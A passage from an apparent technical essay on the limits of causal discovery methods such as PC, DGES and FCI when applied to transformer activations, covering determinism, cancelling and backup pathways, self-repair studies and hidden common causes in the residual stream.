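An actual test may give a different answer. Each prompt in the dataset has its own layer-6 state, so no two rows share a state and can be compared directly. Tests on continuous data instead predict both variables from the conditioning set and check whether the errors are related. A linear regression will not reproduce a nonlinear computation exactly, and its errors for the two variables may well be correlated. The result then depends on what the regression could learn and is only weak evidence of how the transformer's components are connected.

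In exact arithmetic, injectivity could be a problem for sparse selections too. The same analytic argument seems to apply to a single entry of the last-token vector, so one number could identify the prompt. But real models round their numbers. A 16-bit activation has at most 65,536 possible values, so it cannot distinguish 100,000 prompts, and an SAE feature that is zero on most prompts distinguishes very few. Even where one neuron determines another in principle, the relation may be far too irregular for any test to detect. In practice, the problem depends on how well the test can predict an activation from the other recorded activations.

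### Signs of determinism in the data

One symptom is that the graph PC returns depends on the order of the tests. Suppose each of three layers determines the other two, as injectivity implies, and the tests detect this. PC conditions only on variables that are still neighbours of the pair under test, so the edges it removes first limit which tests it can run later.

| Order of tests | Edges deleted | Edge left |
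|---|---|---|
| 1–2, then 1–3, then 2–3 | 1–2 given 3, 1–3 given 2 | 2–3 |
| 2–3, then 1–2, then 1–3 | 2–3 given 1, 1–2 given 3 | 1–3 |

In each case, by the time PC reaches the last pair, the third layer is no longer a neighbour of either member, so PC never runs the test that would delete the edge. Rerunning PC with the variables in a shuffled order can reveal this and takes little compute.

Skipping a test can also help. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example in which the only violation of faithfulness is an independence given a set that includes a downstream variable. Its algorithm excludes that variable from the conditioning set, so it never runs the misleading test and recovers the right graph. In a transformer, the order of the layers justifies the same exclusion. This keeps the edge between layers 1 and 2, because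 PC can no longer condition on layer 3. But layer 3 still loses both its edges, because the tests that remove them condition on earlier layers.

Linear determinism also shows up in the covariance matrix. If X has variance 1 and Y = 2X, the matrix is

[1 2]
[2 4]

The matrix has determinant 1 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 0, so it is singular. One eigenvalue is zero, and its eigenvector, (2, −1), gives the relation 2X − Y = 0. The documentation for *DGES* in the causal-learn software library describes using eigenvalues this way to find deterministic sets.

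Singular covariance matrices are common in transformer data. The residual stream after an MLP is exactly the stream before it plus the MLP's output, so the joint covariance matrix of all three is always singular. In GPT-2 small, an attention head computes 64 numbers at each position and maps them linearly to 768, so the covariance matrix of its output at that position has at least 704 zero eigenvalues.

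A covariance matrix can also be singular just because there are too few prompts. The dataset that Yin and colleagues built from GPT-2 small has 8,551 rows and 32,768 SAE features per layer, so the covariance matrix of one layer's features has rank at most 8,550 even if no feature determines another. More prompts would remove this singularity, but not singularity caused by the architecture.

Checking whether the covariance matrix is singular can miss nonlinear determinism. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X², then X determines Y, but their covariance is zero and the matrix is not singular. A more general check is to predict each variable from the others with a flexible model and look for a conditional variance close to zero.

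Zero conditional variance also makes the tests unreliable. A partial correlation divides by the variation left in each variable after conditioning, so when Y is a linear function of X, the partial correlation of Y and Z given X is 0/0. Software that computes it anyway may return little more than rounding error, which makes the decision to keep or delete the edge arbitrary.

### D-separation

*Causal Networks* (2013) notes that d-separation misses some of the information in graphs with deterministic nodes. A stronger rule, D-separation (with a capital D), uses this information. Shachter (2013), in *Bayes-Ball*, starts with the set of variables we condition on and repeatedly adds every deterministic variable whose parents are all in the set, until no more can be added. In Shachter's example, two coin flips decide whether a contestant wins a prize, so anyone who has seen both coins has "effectively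 observed" the prize.

Mooij (2026) proves in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* that D-separation given a set is the same as ordinary d-separation given the enlarged set. In the chain X → Y → Z, conditioning on X adds Y to the set, and a path with a conditioned endpoint counts as blocked, so the rule implies that Y and Z are independent given X. Under the definitions that Shachter and Mooij use, D-separation also covers the example of the mean, although Garrabrant and colleagues, who gave the example, write that it does not.

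D-separation finds every independence that must hold whatever the functions and probabilities are, provided we know which variables are deterministic. It cannot find independences that depend on a particular function, such as those that arise because the function is injective. It enlarges the conditioning set only from parents to children, so conditioning on layer 3 does not add layers 1 and 2 to the set, even though layer 3 determines both in a trained model.

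The wiring graph of a transformer is known, so an analyst could use D-separation before collecting any data to list the tests whose results determinism fixes. D-separation does not recover the lost arrows, however. If Z had copied X 90% of the time instead of copying Y, the coin data would have had the same distribution, so no method that uses only observational data can tell the two graphs apart.

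### Algorithms that allow for determinism

Li and colleagues avoid PC's mistake by not letting a single independence delete an edge. Their method, DGES, scores graphs, rewarding fit and penalising extra arrows. It first finds minimal deterministic clusters, the smallest sets in which some variables determine another. It then builds a graph greedily, ignoring any independence that arises only because the conditioning set determines one of the two variables. The resulting graph has some surplus edges, which DGES removes by searching exhaustively over each cluster and its neighbours. The usual score contains the logarithm of the residual variance, which goes to minus infinity as the variance goes to zero, so Li and colleagues add a small constant to the variance.

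In place of faithfulness, DGES assumes that the true graph belongs to the single sparsest equivalence class satisfying the Markov condition. The coin chain violates even this assumption, because the chain X → Y → Z and the fork Y ← X → Z both satisfy the Markov condition with two arrows but are not equivalent. The guarantee for DGES excludes such cases by requiring that a variable outside a cluster have fewer parents in the cluster than the cluster's size minus one. A variable outside a cluster of two therefore cannot have any parents in it.

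The census data have the same problem. DGES linked occupation to annual income, and age and sex to adjusted income. That is better than PC's result, which left income isolated. But one income variable is a constant multiple of the other, so the data can't determine which of them occupation should be linked to.

The guarantee is poorly suited to transformers. It covers arrows outside the deterministic clusters and across their boundaries, but arrows within a cluster may remain unidentified, and in a full record of activations nearly every arrow is within a cluster. The method also assumes no hidden common causes, and its exhaustive search takes a lot of computation when there are many clusters.

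Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, get further by assuming linearity, and they allow hidden common causes as well. They write each variable as a weighted sum of independent random sources. Take, for example,

x₁ := s₁,  x₂ := s₂,  x₃ := 2x₁ + 3x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ determine x₃. If the sources are not Gaussian, independent component analysis can recover each source's weight in each variable, which gives x₃ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ in this example. Since s₁ has weight 1 in x₁ and weight 2 in x₃, the effect of x₁ on x₃ is 2/1 = 2. This calculation is valid only if s₁ has no route to x₃ that bypasses x₁. Yang and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which the graph is recoverable, one of which rules out such routes.

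They also require each variable to contain at least one source that a given direct cause lacks. A pure copy fails this requirement, and so does an MLP, because it transforms the vector at one position and adds no new source. Attention can meet it by bringing in information from another position, but only if the words there vary independently, which they rarely do in ordinary text. *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (2012) addresses a narrower problem, finding the direction of causation between two variables when one determines the other. For activations, the order of the layers already gives this direction.

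### Adding noise

Whether adding noise solves the problem depends on where the analyst adds it. Adding noise to the recorded values of Y after the run does not restore the arrow Y → Z, because that noise never reached Z. The noisy record of Y is still independent of Z given X. It is also a less accurate measure of the value Z was computed from, so X and Z are now dependent given the record, and PC draws a false arrow from X to Z.

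Noise added to Y during the forward pass reaches Z, so it can make the arrow from Y to Z detectable, but this takes many prompts when the noise is small. Suppose X has variance 1, Y is X plus noise, and Z is Y plus independent noise of variance 1, all Gaussian. If the noise in Y has a standard deviation of 0.1, the partial correlation of Y and Z given X is about 0.1, and a test at the 5% level needs roughly 800 prompts to detect it 80% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the test needs nearly 80,000.

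Larger noise makes the test easier, but it also makes the system being studied less like the original model, because later layers then respond to activations that no prompt would have produced. Small noise may not hide the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the prompt can still be recovered from a layer's states if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the states that different next tokens would produce. An analyst who perturbs activations during the run is also doing an experiment rather than relying on passive observation.

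### Factored space models

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph with a factored space model, which starts from independent sources of randomness, called factors, and treats every variable as a function of them. For two coins, the factors are the flips U₁ and U₂. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The history of U₁ is {U₁}, the history of U₂ is {U₂}, and the history of M, which records whether the coins match, is {U₁, U₂}. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors, so U₁ and U₂ are structurally independent, but U₁ and M are not.

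With fair coins, U₁ and M happen to be statistically independent, since the chance of a match is 50% whatever the first coin shows. But if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, a match is slightly more likely when the first coin lands heads. Structural independence does not include such coincidences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every choice of the factors' probabilities.

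Conditioning adds a second requirement to the definition of a history. If we learn that the coins match, only 00 and 11 remain, and each coin now determines the other. We therefore also require that the remaining outcomes include every combination of the values still possible inside the set with those still possible outside it. The set {1} fails because each coin can still be 0 or 1, but 01 and 10 are no longer possible. Given a match, each coin's history is {1, 2}, so the coins are structurally dependent, just as two causes are when we condition on a collider.

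This definition handles determinism without a special rule. In the chain with Y = f(X), fixing X makes Y a constant. A constant depends on no factors, so its history is empty and cannot overlap with Z's. Y and Z are therefore structurally independent given X. Structural independence does not satisfy the intersection property, so the argument that excluded every graph does not apply.

The forum post recommends factored space models for neural networks. These models can represent the independences that graphs cannot, but it is less clear that they can recover a circuit. Garrabrant and colleagues express interest in applying them to interpretability but do not develop the idea, and their theorem covers only finite spaces. If the whole prompt is the only source of randomness, there is one factor, and every activation that varies has the same history. A prompt template with two independently filled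 slots provides two factors, and histories would then show which slots an activation depends on. But once a layer depends on both slots, it has the same history as every layer after it. A history records the source of an activation's variation but not the components that variation passed through.

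## Pathways that cancel or back each other up

Faithfulness can also fail among noisy variables, as in the earlier cancellation example. The same thing can happen with three activations from successive layers:

X := U_X,  Y := 2X + U_Y,  Z := 0.5Y − X

The two U terms are independent with variance 1, and U_Y stands for inputs to Y that the analyst did not record. The two paths from X to Z cancel, leaving Z = 0.5U_Y, so X and Z are independent.

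The correlation is 0.89 between X and Y and 0.45 between Y and Z, so PC again returns a collider, X → Y ← Z. This graph is missing one true arrow and reverses another.

Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, explains why a cancelling triangle is especially troublesome. The collider fits the data perfectly, so nothing in the data reveals the mistake. If both paths had an intermediate variable, as in X → Y → Z and X → W → Z, the cancellation would produce a contradiction. Y and W would be independent given X alone. But the independence of X and Z would imply that Y and W are both colliders, which would make Z a common cause of Y and W and keep them dependent given X. No graph fits both independences, so the analyst would at least know that something was wrong.

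Transformers are full of triangles, because the residual stream carries each component's output to every later layer. The order of the layers helps, since it rules out an arrow from Z back to Y. Without the arrow X → Z, Y would then have to be the middle of a chain, and X and Z would be independent given Y. In these data they are perfectly correlated given Y, so the contradiction returns. It has two possible explanations, however. The paths may cancel, or an unrecorded activation H may feed both Y and Z:

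Y := 2X + H,  Z := 0.5H

This model produces exactly the same data without any arrow from X or Y to Z. Changing Y in an experiment would distinguish the two models, because Z would change only in the first.

If the analyst can rule out hidden common causes, the order of the layers also makes it possible to find cancelling pathways by regressing each activation on earlier ones. Regressing Z on X and Y together gives weights of −1 and 0.5, even though X and Z are uncorrelated. Including too few earlier activations can hide a cancellation, but including many brings back the problem of determinism, because there may be no variation left to test. If U_Y were tiny, for example, X would almost determine Y, and their separate weights could not be estimated reliably.

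### How likely is exact cancellation?

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero. If X → Y has weight a, Y → Z has weight b and X → Z has weight c, the two paths from X to Z cancel only when c = −ab. The weights that satisfy this equation form a surface in the three-dimensional space of weights. A surface has no volume, so weights drawn from any distribution with a density have probability zero of landing on it. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, describe this as perhaps the most powerful defence of the assumption and note that it covers Gaussian and discrete models.

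In *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024) prove a related result for all distributions that satisfy the Markov condition on a given graph. The faithful ones form an open and dense set, which means that a small enough change to a faithful distribution leaves it faithful, and that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it. They caution that faithfulness may not be typical in narrower classes of distributions. A trained transformer belongs to a narrow class, since its functions are fixed and only the prompts vary. Changing its weights slightly would also not remove the violations of faithfulness that come from determinism.

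Critics object that real systems do not get their parameters at random. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* (Andersen, 2013) compares unfaithful systems to rational numbers, which have measure zero among the real numbers but are common in practice because people don't pick numbers at random. Some systems survive because their pathways balance. Sea slugs in estuaries, for example, live in water whose salinity changes with the tides, and slugs with poorly balanced mechanisms for handling those changes left fewer offspring. Ion pumps and a mantle that can seal itself keep the salt inside the slugs' cells steady, so internal and external salinity are independent over a wide range even though they are causally connected.

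Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that control systems in general violate faithfulness, and that they still do so when their parameters change. In a room with a good thermostat, the indoor temperature barely correlates with the weather, although the weather affects it strongly. This argument applies only weakly to a transformer's forward pass, because a thermostat needs a feedback loop to measure the room and correct any error, and a forward pass has no loops. A later component can subtract what an earlier one wrote, but if it subtracts slightly too little, the remainder stays unless another component happens to remove it.

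Andersen's argument applies better, because training selects weights for their results much as evolution selects slugs. It is less clear that training would favor complete cancellation. A component that tempers an overconfident prediction could be useful, but one that always removed another's entire contribution would make both useless, at least for that output.

Weinberger replies to Andersen that a process that coordinates the parameters is a cause and belongs in the graph. In one example, a city improves its roads, which makes people drive faster, and hires just enough police to offset the extra deaths. Road quality and deaths look unrelated only while the policy is fixed. Faithfulness holds again once the model includes the policy as a variable and some of its values leave the two effects unbalanced. For a transformer, the coordinating process is training, so the data would have to include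 activations from other checkpoints or training runs. This may save faithfulness as a general principle, but it does little to help someone analysing one finished model, whose training history does not vary.

The reasoning behind the proof that language models are injective also suggests that training does not make paths cancel exactly. Under the same assumptions, the covariance between two activations over a fixed set of prompts is an analytic function of the weights, so training should not make it exactly zero unless it is zero for every choice of weights. The argument is not conclusive, because computers round weights to a finite set of values, but exact cancellation is still very unlikely. The argument does not rule out paths that nearly cancel.

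### Near-cancellation and sample size

If the direct weight in the example were −0.995 instead of −1, the correlation between X and Z would be 0.01. Detecting it with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 78,000 independent samples. With much less data, PC will usually delete the edge and make the same mistake as before. Andersen argues that near-violations deserve as much concern as exact ones, because researchers cannot tell them apart without already knowing the graph.

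Zhang and Spirtes therefore proposed a stronger assumption. A distribution is λ-strong-faithful if, whenever a set S fails to d-separate two variables, their partial correlation given S exceeds λ in absolute value. Setting λ to zero gives essentially the ordinary assumption. Under ordinary faithfulness, PC finds the right equivalence class given enough data, but there is no limit on how much it may need. With a positive λ, one sample size can be enough for every distribution that meets the condition. The required sample size grows with 1/λ², so detecting correlations ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data.

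Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, studied how often linear models meet this stronger condition. The weights that make a given partial correlation zero form a surface in the space of possible weights. Strong faithfulness also excludes a thin slab around each surface, and the slabs have volume, while the surfaces have none. Some slabs exclude models just because an arrow is weak, even if no pathways cancel. If a graph has 100 arrows with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, there is a 63% chance that at least one weight lies within 0.01 of zero. In their simulations, the excluded volume grew markedly as they added cycles (loops that appear when we ignore the directions of the arrows). For several types of graph, the fraction of models that are strongly faithful falls exponentially as the graph gets larger and denser.

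This is discouraging for the wiring graph of a transformer, which is large and almost as dense as possible. But the calculation assumes random weights, which trained models do not have, and it counts all missed arrows equally. Missing an arrow with a weight of 0.005 may not matter. Near-cancellation is worse because it can hide an arrow as strong as the −0.995 in the example.

Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, found the same pattern in nonlinear data. They generated datasets from small random neural networks with known causal graphs. Even with six variables and sparse connections, only about half of the distributions were strongly faithful at λ = 0.03, and about 20% at λ = 0.1. They also tried to recover graphs of five variables by training neural networks on every possible set of parents and scoring every possible graph. This succeeded for 34 of 90 datasets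 with 2,500 samples and for 35 with 8,000.

They also tested four published methods that use neural networks for causal discovery. On graphs of 10 variables, more data did not consistently improve the results. The best of the four, DiBS, stopped improving at around 800 samples. The methods did worse on datasets with a lower estimated λ (the rank correlation between λ and the number of errors was −0.46). Olko and colleagues conclude that the field needs a different approach. The plateau supports this for the methods they tested, but their largest datasets had about a tenth of the samples needed to detect a correlation of 0.01.

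Some algorithms avoid assuming faithfulness by assuming something else, such as a particular form of noise. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 algorithms under eight kinds of violated assumption. It lists all of them except PC and GES (a score-based method) as designed to handle unfaithful distributions. Methods that search for a graph by gradient descent were fairly robust overall, but not when the researchers rescaled the variables. This matters for activations, whose scale can differ greatly between components and layers. None of the 12 algorithms allows for hidden common causes.

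An analyst of a transformer at least has plenty of data. Running 78,000 prompts through a small model takes little compute, whereas a medical study of that size would be a major undertaking. With the 8,551 sentences that Yin and colleagues used, a test can reliably detect correlations only down to about 0.03. Detecting a correlation of 0.01 while testing all 12,090 pairs of components in GPT-2 small, and keeping the chance of any false positive below 5%, takes roughly 300,000 prompts, which is still feasible. But the prompts must be independent draws, and a template with a few dozen names and places cannot supply that many. A test of the two variables alone cannot detect an exact cancellation, however much data it uses.

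### Opposition and backup in language models

Researchers first noticed compensation between components while studying how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. Heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. When researchers ablated these heads by replacing their outputs with uninformative values, other heads, which they named "backup name movers", contributed more and made up for part of the loss. Later work attributed some of this compensation to copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of a token that the model is already about to predict. If the name movers stop promoting a name, this head has less to suppress.

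McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish two ways a network could compensate for an ablation. Suppose a component computes x = u from the input u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is a later component's contribution.

| | Later component | y on ordinary runs | y after setting x to 0 | Does x predict y on ordinary runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | f = −x | 0 | 0 | no |
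| Self-repair | f = 0 if x = u, otherwise f = u | u | u | yes, perfectly |

Ablating x leaves y unchanged under both erasure and self-repair, but data from ordinary runs look very different in the two cases. Erasure hides the influence of x on y because the paths between them cancel. Self-repair preserves the correlation between x and y but hides the backup component, because f is zero on every ordinary prompt. PC would find f independent of everything and draw no arrows to or from it, just as it would for a ReLU neuron whose input stays negative throughout a dataset. The measure-zero argument doesn't rule this out, because a backup can stay off on every ordinary prompt without finely balanced weights.

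McGrath and colleagues looked for both patterns in Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. They ablated an attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how later layers' direct contributions to the predicted token's score changed. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLPs, which normally lowered the top token's score, lowered it less. When they ablated layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from these MLPs. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the lost score.

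Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several models on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the gap between a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score and the drop in that score when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

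Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from any later head or neuron. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they call the figure a rough indication. Another part comes from small sets of neurons whose output opposes the head's on ordinary runs and weakens when the head is removed, and these neurons differ from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

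When one component opposes another as strongly as these studies report, the correlation weakens but remains detectable. Suppose a head adds x to a score, a later component subtracts 0.7x, and the rest of the score is independent of x and has the same variance as x. The subtraction lowers the correlation between x and the score from 0.71 to 0.29, which raises the number of prompts needed to detect it from about 13 to about 93. The later component would have to remove 99% of x to lower the correlation to 0.01.

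### Varying the dose

A single ablation cannot show whether a later component switched on in response or had been opposing the ablated one all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026) addressed this by changing an activation in steps. They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. For each model, they kept the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. In each model, a core of one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers.

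They then set the core to a dose λ, which is unrelated to the λ of strong faithfulness. At λ = 1 the core keeps its normal value, at λ = −1 it takes its value from the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it sits halfway between. At each dose they measured the contribution of later "directions", such as single neurons or parts of a head's output. A direction's contribution is the amount by which the gap shrinks when its activation is swapped for its value on the partner statement in the same altered model. They fitted a straight line to each:

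E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ shows how much of the core's signal reaches the answer through the direction, and with which sign. A direction with a positive slope is called a relay, and one with a negative slope is called a counterweight. In Gemma, for instance, a neuron that promotes the word "wrong" contributed −2.1 on ordinary runs, summed over true and false statements, and +1.1 when the core took its partner's value.

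Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. A direction counted if its slope was reliably different from zero, even if a straight line fitted it poorly. Separate evidence supports the linearity. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 well, explaining between 65 and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A quadratic curve predicted them better, so the responses bend slightly, and most of them levelled off beyond λ = −1.

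These results are evidence against a switch that flips at some threshold, at least for the directions tested. The ratio of 52 to 16 describes the sample, not how common counterweights are in the models, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They chose them from the weights alone, before running any doses, which guards against picking directions that happened to respond. But in Qwen the vocabulary scan marked 6,310 directions, and the tested set contained only 22, of which 16 could receive the core's signal.

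The researchers repeated the experiment on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had chosen the heads. They used two name movers in layer 9 as the core. Seven of the ten heads that the core could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five backup name movers. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, about seven times the next largest. Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled the copy-suppression head that it depends on.

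If this account is right, much of what looked like backup is opposition that is present on every ordinary run and that an ablation removes. That would help causal discovery from observation, because such opposition affects the observational data, whereas backup that appears only after an ablation does not. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that provide this second kind of backup, which would have slopes near zero until something activated them.

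When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names. This shows that the backup heads can do the name movers' job, and suggests that the name movers normally remove a signal that would trigger the backup heads. It does not show whether the backup heads respond to that signal gradually or only above a threshold.

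### Does any measured case cancel exactly?

GPT-2 and other models that use full layer normalisation have one exact cancellation built in. If a component adds the same number to every entry of the residual vector, the mean rises by that number too, and normalisation subtracts the mean. The direct effect on each entry and the effect through the mean cancel for every prompt and every choice of weights, so the measure-zero argument does not exclude this case. The cancellation does little harm, since nothing after the normalisation depends on the shift.

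No reported case among the learned pathways clearly reaches exact cancellation. Compensation in Chinchilla restored at most about 70% of the lost score, and from layer 14 onwards it was consistently smaller than the effect it offset. In the dose experiments, the core neurons kept more than half of the total effect despite their counterweights. But that figure is weak evidence about how often cancellation occurs, because a neuron whose effects cancelled completely would never have qualified for a core.

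Rushing and Nanda were better placed to find such a case because they measured each head's direct contribution separately from the effect of removing it. The closest candidate is head 14 in layer 20 of Pythia-410M. It has a substantial direct effect, but across 5,000 tokens they saw no clear relation between the size of that effect and the change in the score when they ablated the head. They suggest that later components may compensate almost completely for the removal of such a head. The same result could arise if those components compensated too little on some tokens and too much on others. The head would then influence most individual predictions, but a test for linear correlation might not detect this.

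## Hidden common causes in the residual stream

An unrecorded common cause usually makes two activations look connected when neither affects the other. Causal sufficiency assumes that there are no such causes, but a transformer's architecture makes them hard to avoid. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, where every later component can read it. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 1 can feed 144 later components. If an analyst doesn't record that head, it could be a hidden common cause of any of the 10,296 pairs among them.

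Suppose an early component writes r, and two later activations both read it:

A := r + u,  B := r + v

Here r, u and v are independent with variance 1, and there is no arrow between A and B. A has variance 2 and its covariance with B is 1, so regressing B on A gives a coefficient of 1/2. An analyst who recorded only A and B might conclude that raising A by 1 raises B by 0.5, but changing A would have no effect on B. Recording more prompts would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. Adding r to the regression gives A a coefficient of 0.

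Joshi and colleagues describe how a layer's activations may accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request, but only because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

Hidden common causes mislead discovery methods more in some systems than in others. *Mask2Cause* (2026), which studies time series rather than activations, tested a method on ten recorded variables, four of which shared a hidden cause about as strong as the real links. In a linear system, the method scored nonexistent links among those four 10 to 22% higher than other nonexistent links. In Lorenz-96, a chaotic model of the atmosphere, it scored them only 1% higher.

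### What analysts leave out

Unmodelled heads and MLPs are the most obvious hidden causes. An omitted component directly affects two others only if both read from the directions it writes to, which limits the problem somewhat. *Talking Heads* found that models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, which later layers read.

Token identity and position enter the residual stream before the first layer. Two features that both respond to the word "bank" will correlate even if neither affects the other. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position, so two features that both fade towards the end of a prompt will also correlate. Words elsewhere in the prompt that tend to occur together can make features correlate in the same way.

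Layer normalisation divides everything a component reads by one shared number. Suppose two neurons would otherwise receive independent inputs, each with mean 2 and variance 1, but normalisation halves both inputs on half the prompts. The inputs then have a correlation of 0.29. *Circuit Tracing*, a method from Anthropic, builds a separate graph for each prompt. According to course slides from UNC Charlotte, it fixes the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values for that prompt, which makes the connections between features linear. The denominator cannot be a common cause while it is fixed, but it varies across a dataset of prompts, so the analyst would have to record it.

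The reconstruction error of an SAE is harder to deal with. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the SAE, a linear function of the original activation vector predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, so the error is not independent noise. Later layers also use what the SAE misses. Replacing activations with SAE reconstructions made the model's predictions worse, and both the linearly predictable part of the error and the rest contributed in proportion to their size. Training a larger SAE helps only partly, since larger SAEs mostly had high error in the same contexts as smaller ones.

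Even a small error can produce a false edge. If the recorded features captured 90% of the variance of r in the example above, A and B would still have a partial correlation of about 0.09. A test at the 5% level would detect this correlation 80% of the time with about 950 prompts.

An analyst can compute the reconstruction error exactly by subtracting the reconstruction from the activation. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) writes each activation as a sum of features plus an error term and keeps both in the forward pass. The *circuit-tracer* package on PyPI includes "error nodes" in its graphs and computes their direct effects on features and outputs. But an error vector has as many entries as the activation and no obvious meaning.

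Finally, the SAE may divide concepts badly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists two assumptions behind SAE studies: that features do not break down into simpler ones, and that the SAE captures every causally relevant feature. If the SAE splits one concept into two features and the analyst records only one, the other may be a hidden common cause. If it merges hunger and thirst into one feature, that feature's value does not determine the value of either concept. Differences between SAEs can also be mistaken for computation by the model. Yin and colleagues traced a layer-11 feature for "himself" back to a layer-10 feature for "-self" words in general, and concluded that the later feature drops the other words. The SAEs for the two layers may instead divide the same concept differently.

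### Why recording everything does not help

It is natural to reply that nothing in a transformer needs to stay hidden, since an analyst can record every activation.

The trouble is that a complete record leaves nothing to test. Conditioning on a layer's full state, s, fixes everything the model computes from it, so A and B look independent even where A feeds B. To see this in the example, compare the original model with one in which A does affect B:

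B := 0.3A + r + v

| Recorded besides A and B | Coefficient of A with no arrow | Coefficient of A when the true effect is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| r | 0 | 0.3 |
| r and u | undefined | undefined |

With only A and B recorded, the regression finds a strong effect in both models. Adding r gives the right answer in both. Adding u as well makes A an exact sum of two other predictors, so the regression can no longer distinguish the models. Recording more variables helps satisfy the sufficiency assumption but undermines faithfulness.

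Statisticians face a milder form of this conflict when they estimate a treatment's effect from observational data. They need to adjust for the common causes of the treatment and the outcome, but they also need overlap, which means that treated and untreated cases both occur at every combination of values of the adjusted variables. Adjusting for more variables makes hidden common causes less likely, but as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, it also makes the treatment more predictable. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) prove in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* that a strict form of overlap limits the average difference between the two groups' covariate means, and that this limit gets tighter as the number of covariates grows. Patients with the same medical records sometimes get different treatments, but in a transformer s fully determines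 A, so overlap fails completely.

The number of prompts needed to detect an effect rises before the record is complete. Suppose the true effect is 0.3 and the analyst records r. Detecting the effect with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 93 prompts. If the analyst also records other activations that predict 98% of the variance of u, but nothing about v, it takes about 4,400.

### Recording some of the activations

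A useful record includes the common causes of A and B but does not fully determine A. In the example, recording r alone is enough because u and v are independent. In a transformer, a prompt template with independently filled slots may provide such independent sources of variation, but we have no reason to expect them in ordinary text.

We could also choose a different record for each target. Consider one neuron in the layer-8 MLP of GPT-2 small, at one token position. Its input is a weighted sum of the residual vector's entries after normalisation. The residual vector is the sum of the token embedding, the position embedding and the outputs of 103 earlier heads and MLPs. We can split the neuron's input into 105 contributions plus a constant, and record these contributions instead of the whole state. Nothing that feeds the neuron directly is then hidden. If we regress the neuron's input on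 the contributions, each gets a coefficient of exactly 1, unless some are linear combinations of others.

This solves the statistical problem but makes discovery almost redundant, since the analyst used the weights to calculate the contributions and already knew that they add up. The neuron's input is constant given the 105 numbers, so the same record cannot show what the neuron affects, and the analyst has to make a new record for each new target.

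### Methods that allow for hidden causes

In the two-variable example, FCI uses the order of the layers to return an edge with an arrowhead at B and a circle at A. This edge does not determine whether A causes B or the two share a hidden cause.

FCI's output would be less useful on a larger record. FCI estimates a graph that *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) describes as a projection of the full graph onto the recorded variables. This projection links two variables if no set of other recorded variables can separate them. Since almost every component has an arrow to every later one, the correct projection links almost every pair, and its arrows mostly repeat the wiring graph. If FCI returned a sparse graph, the missing edges would reflect effects too weak to detect or violations of faithfulness, which FCI still assumes.

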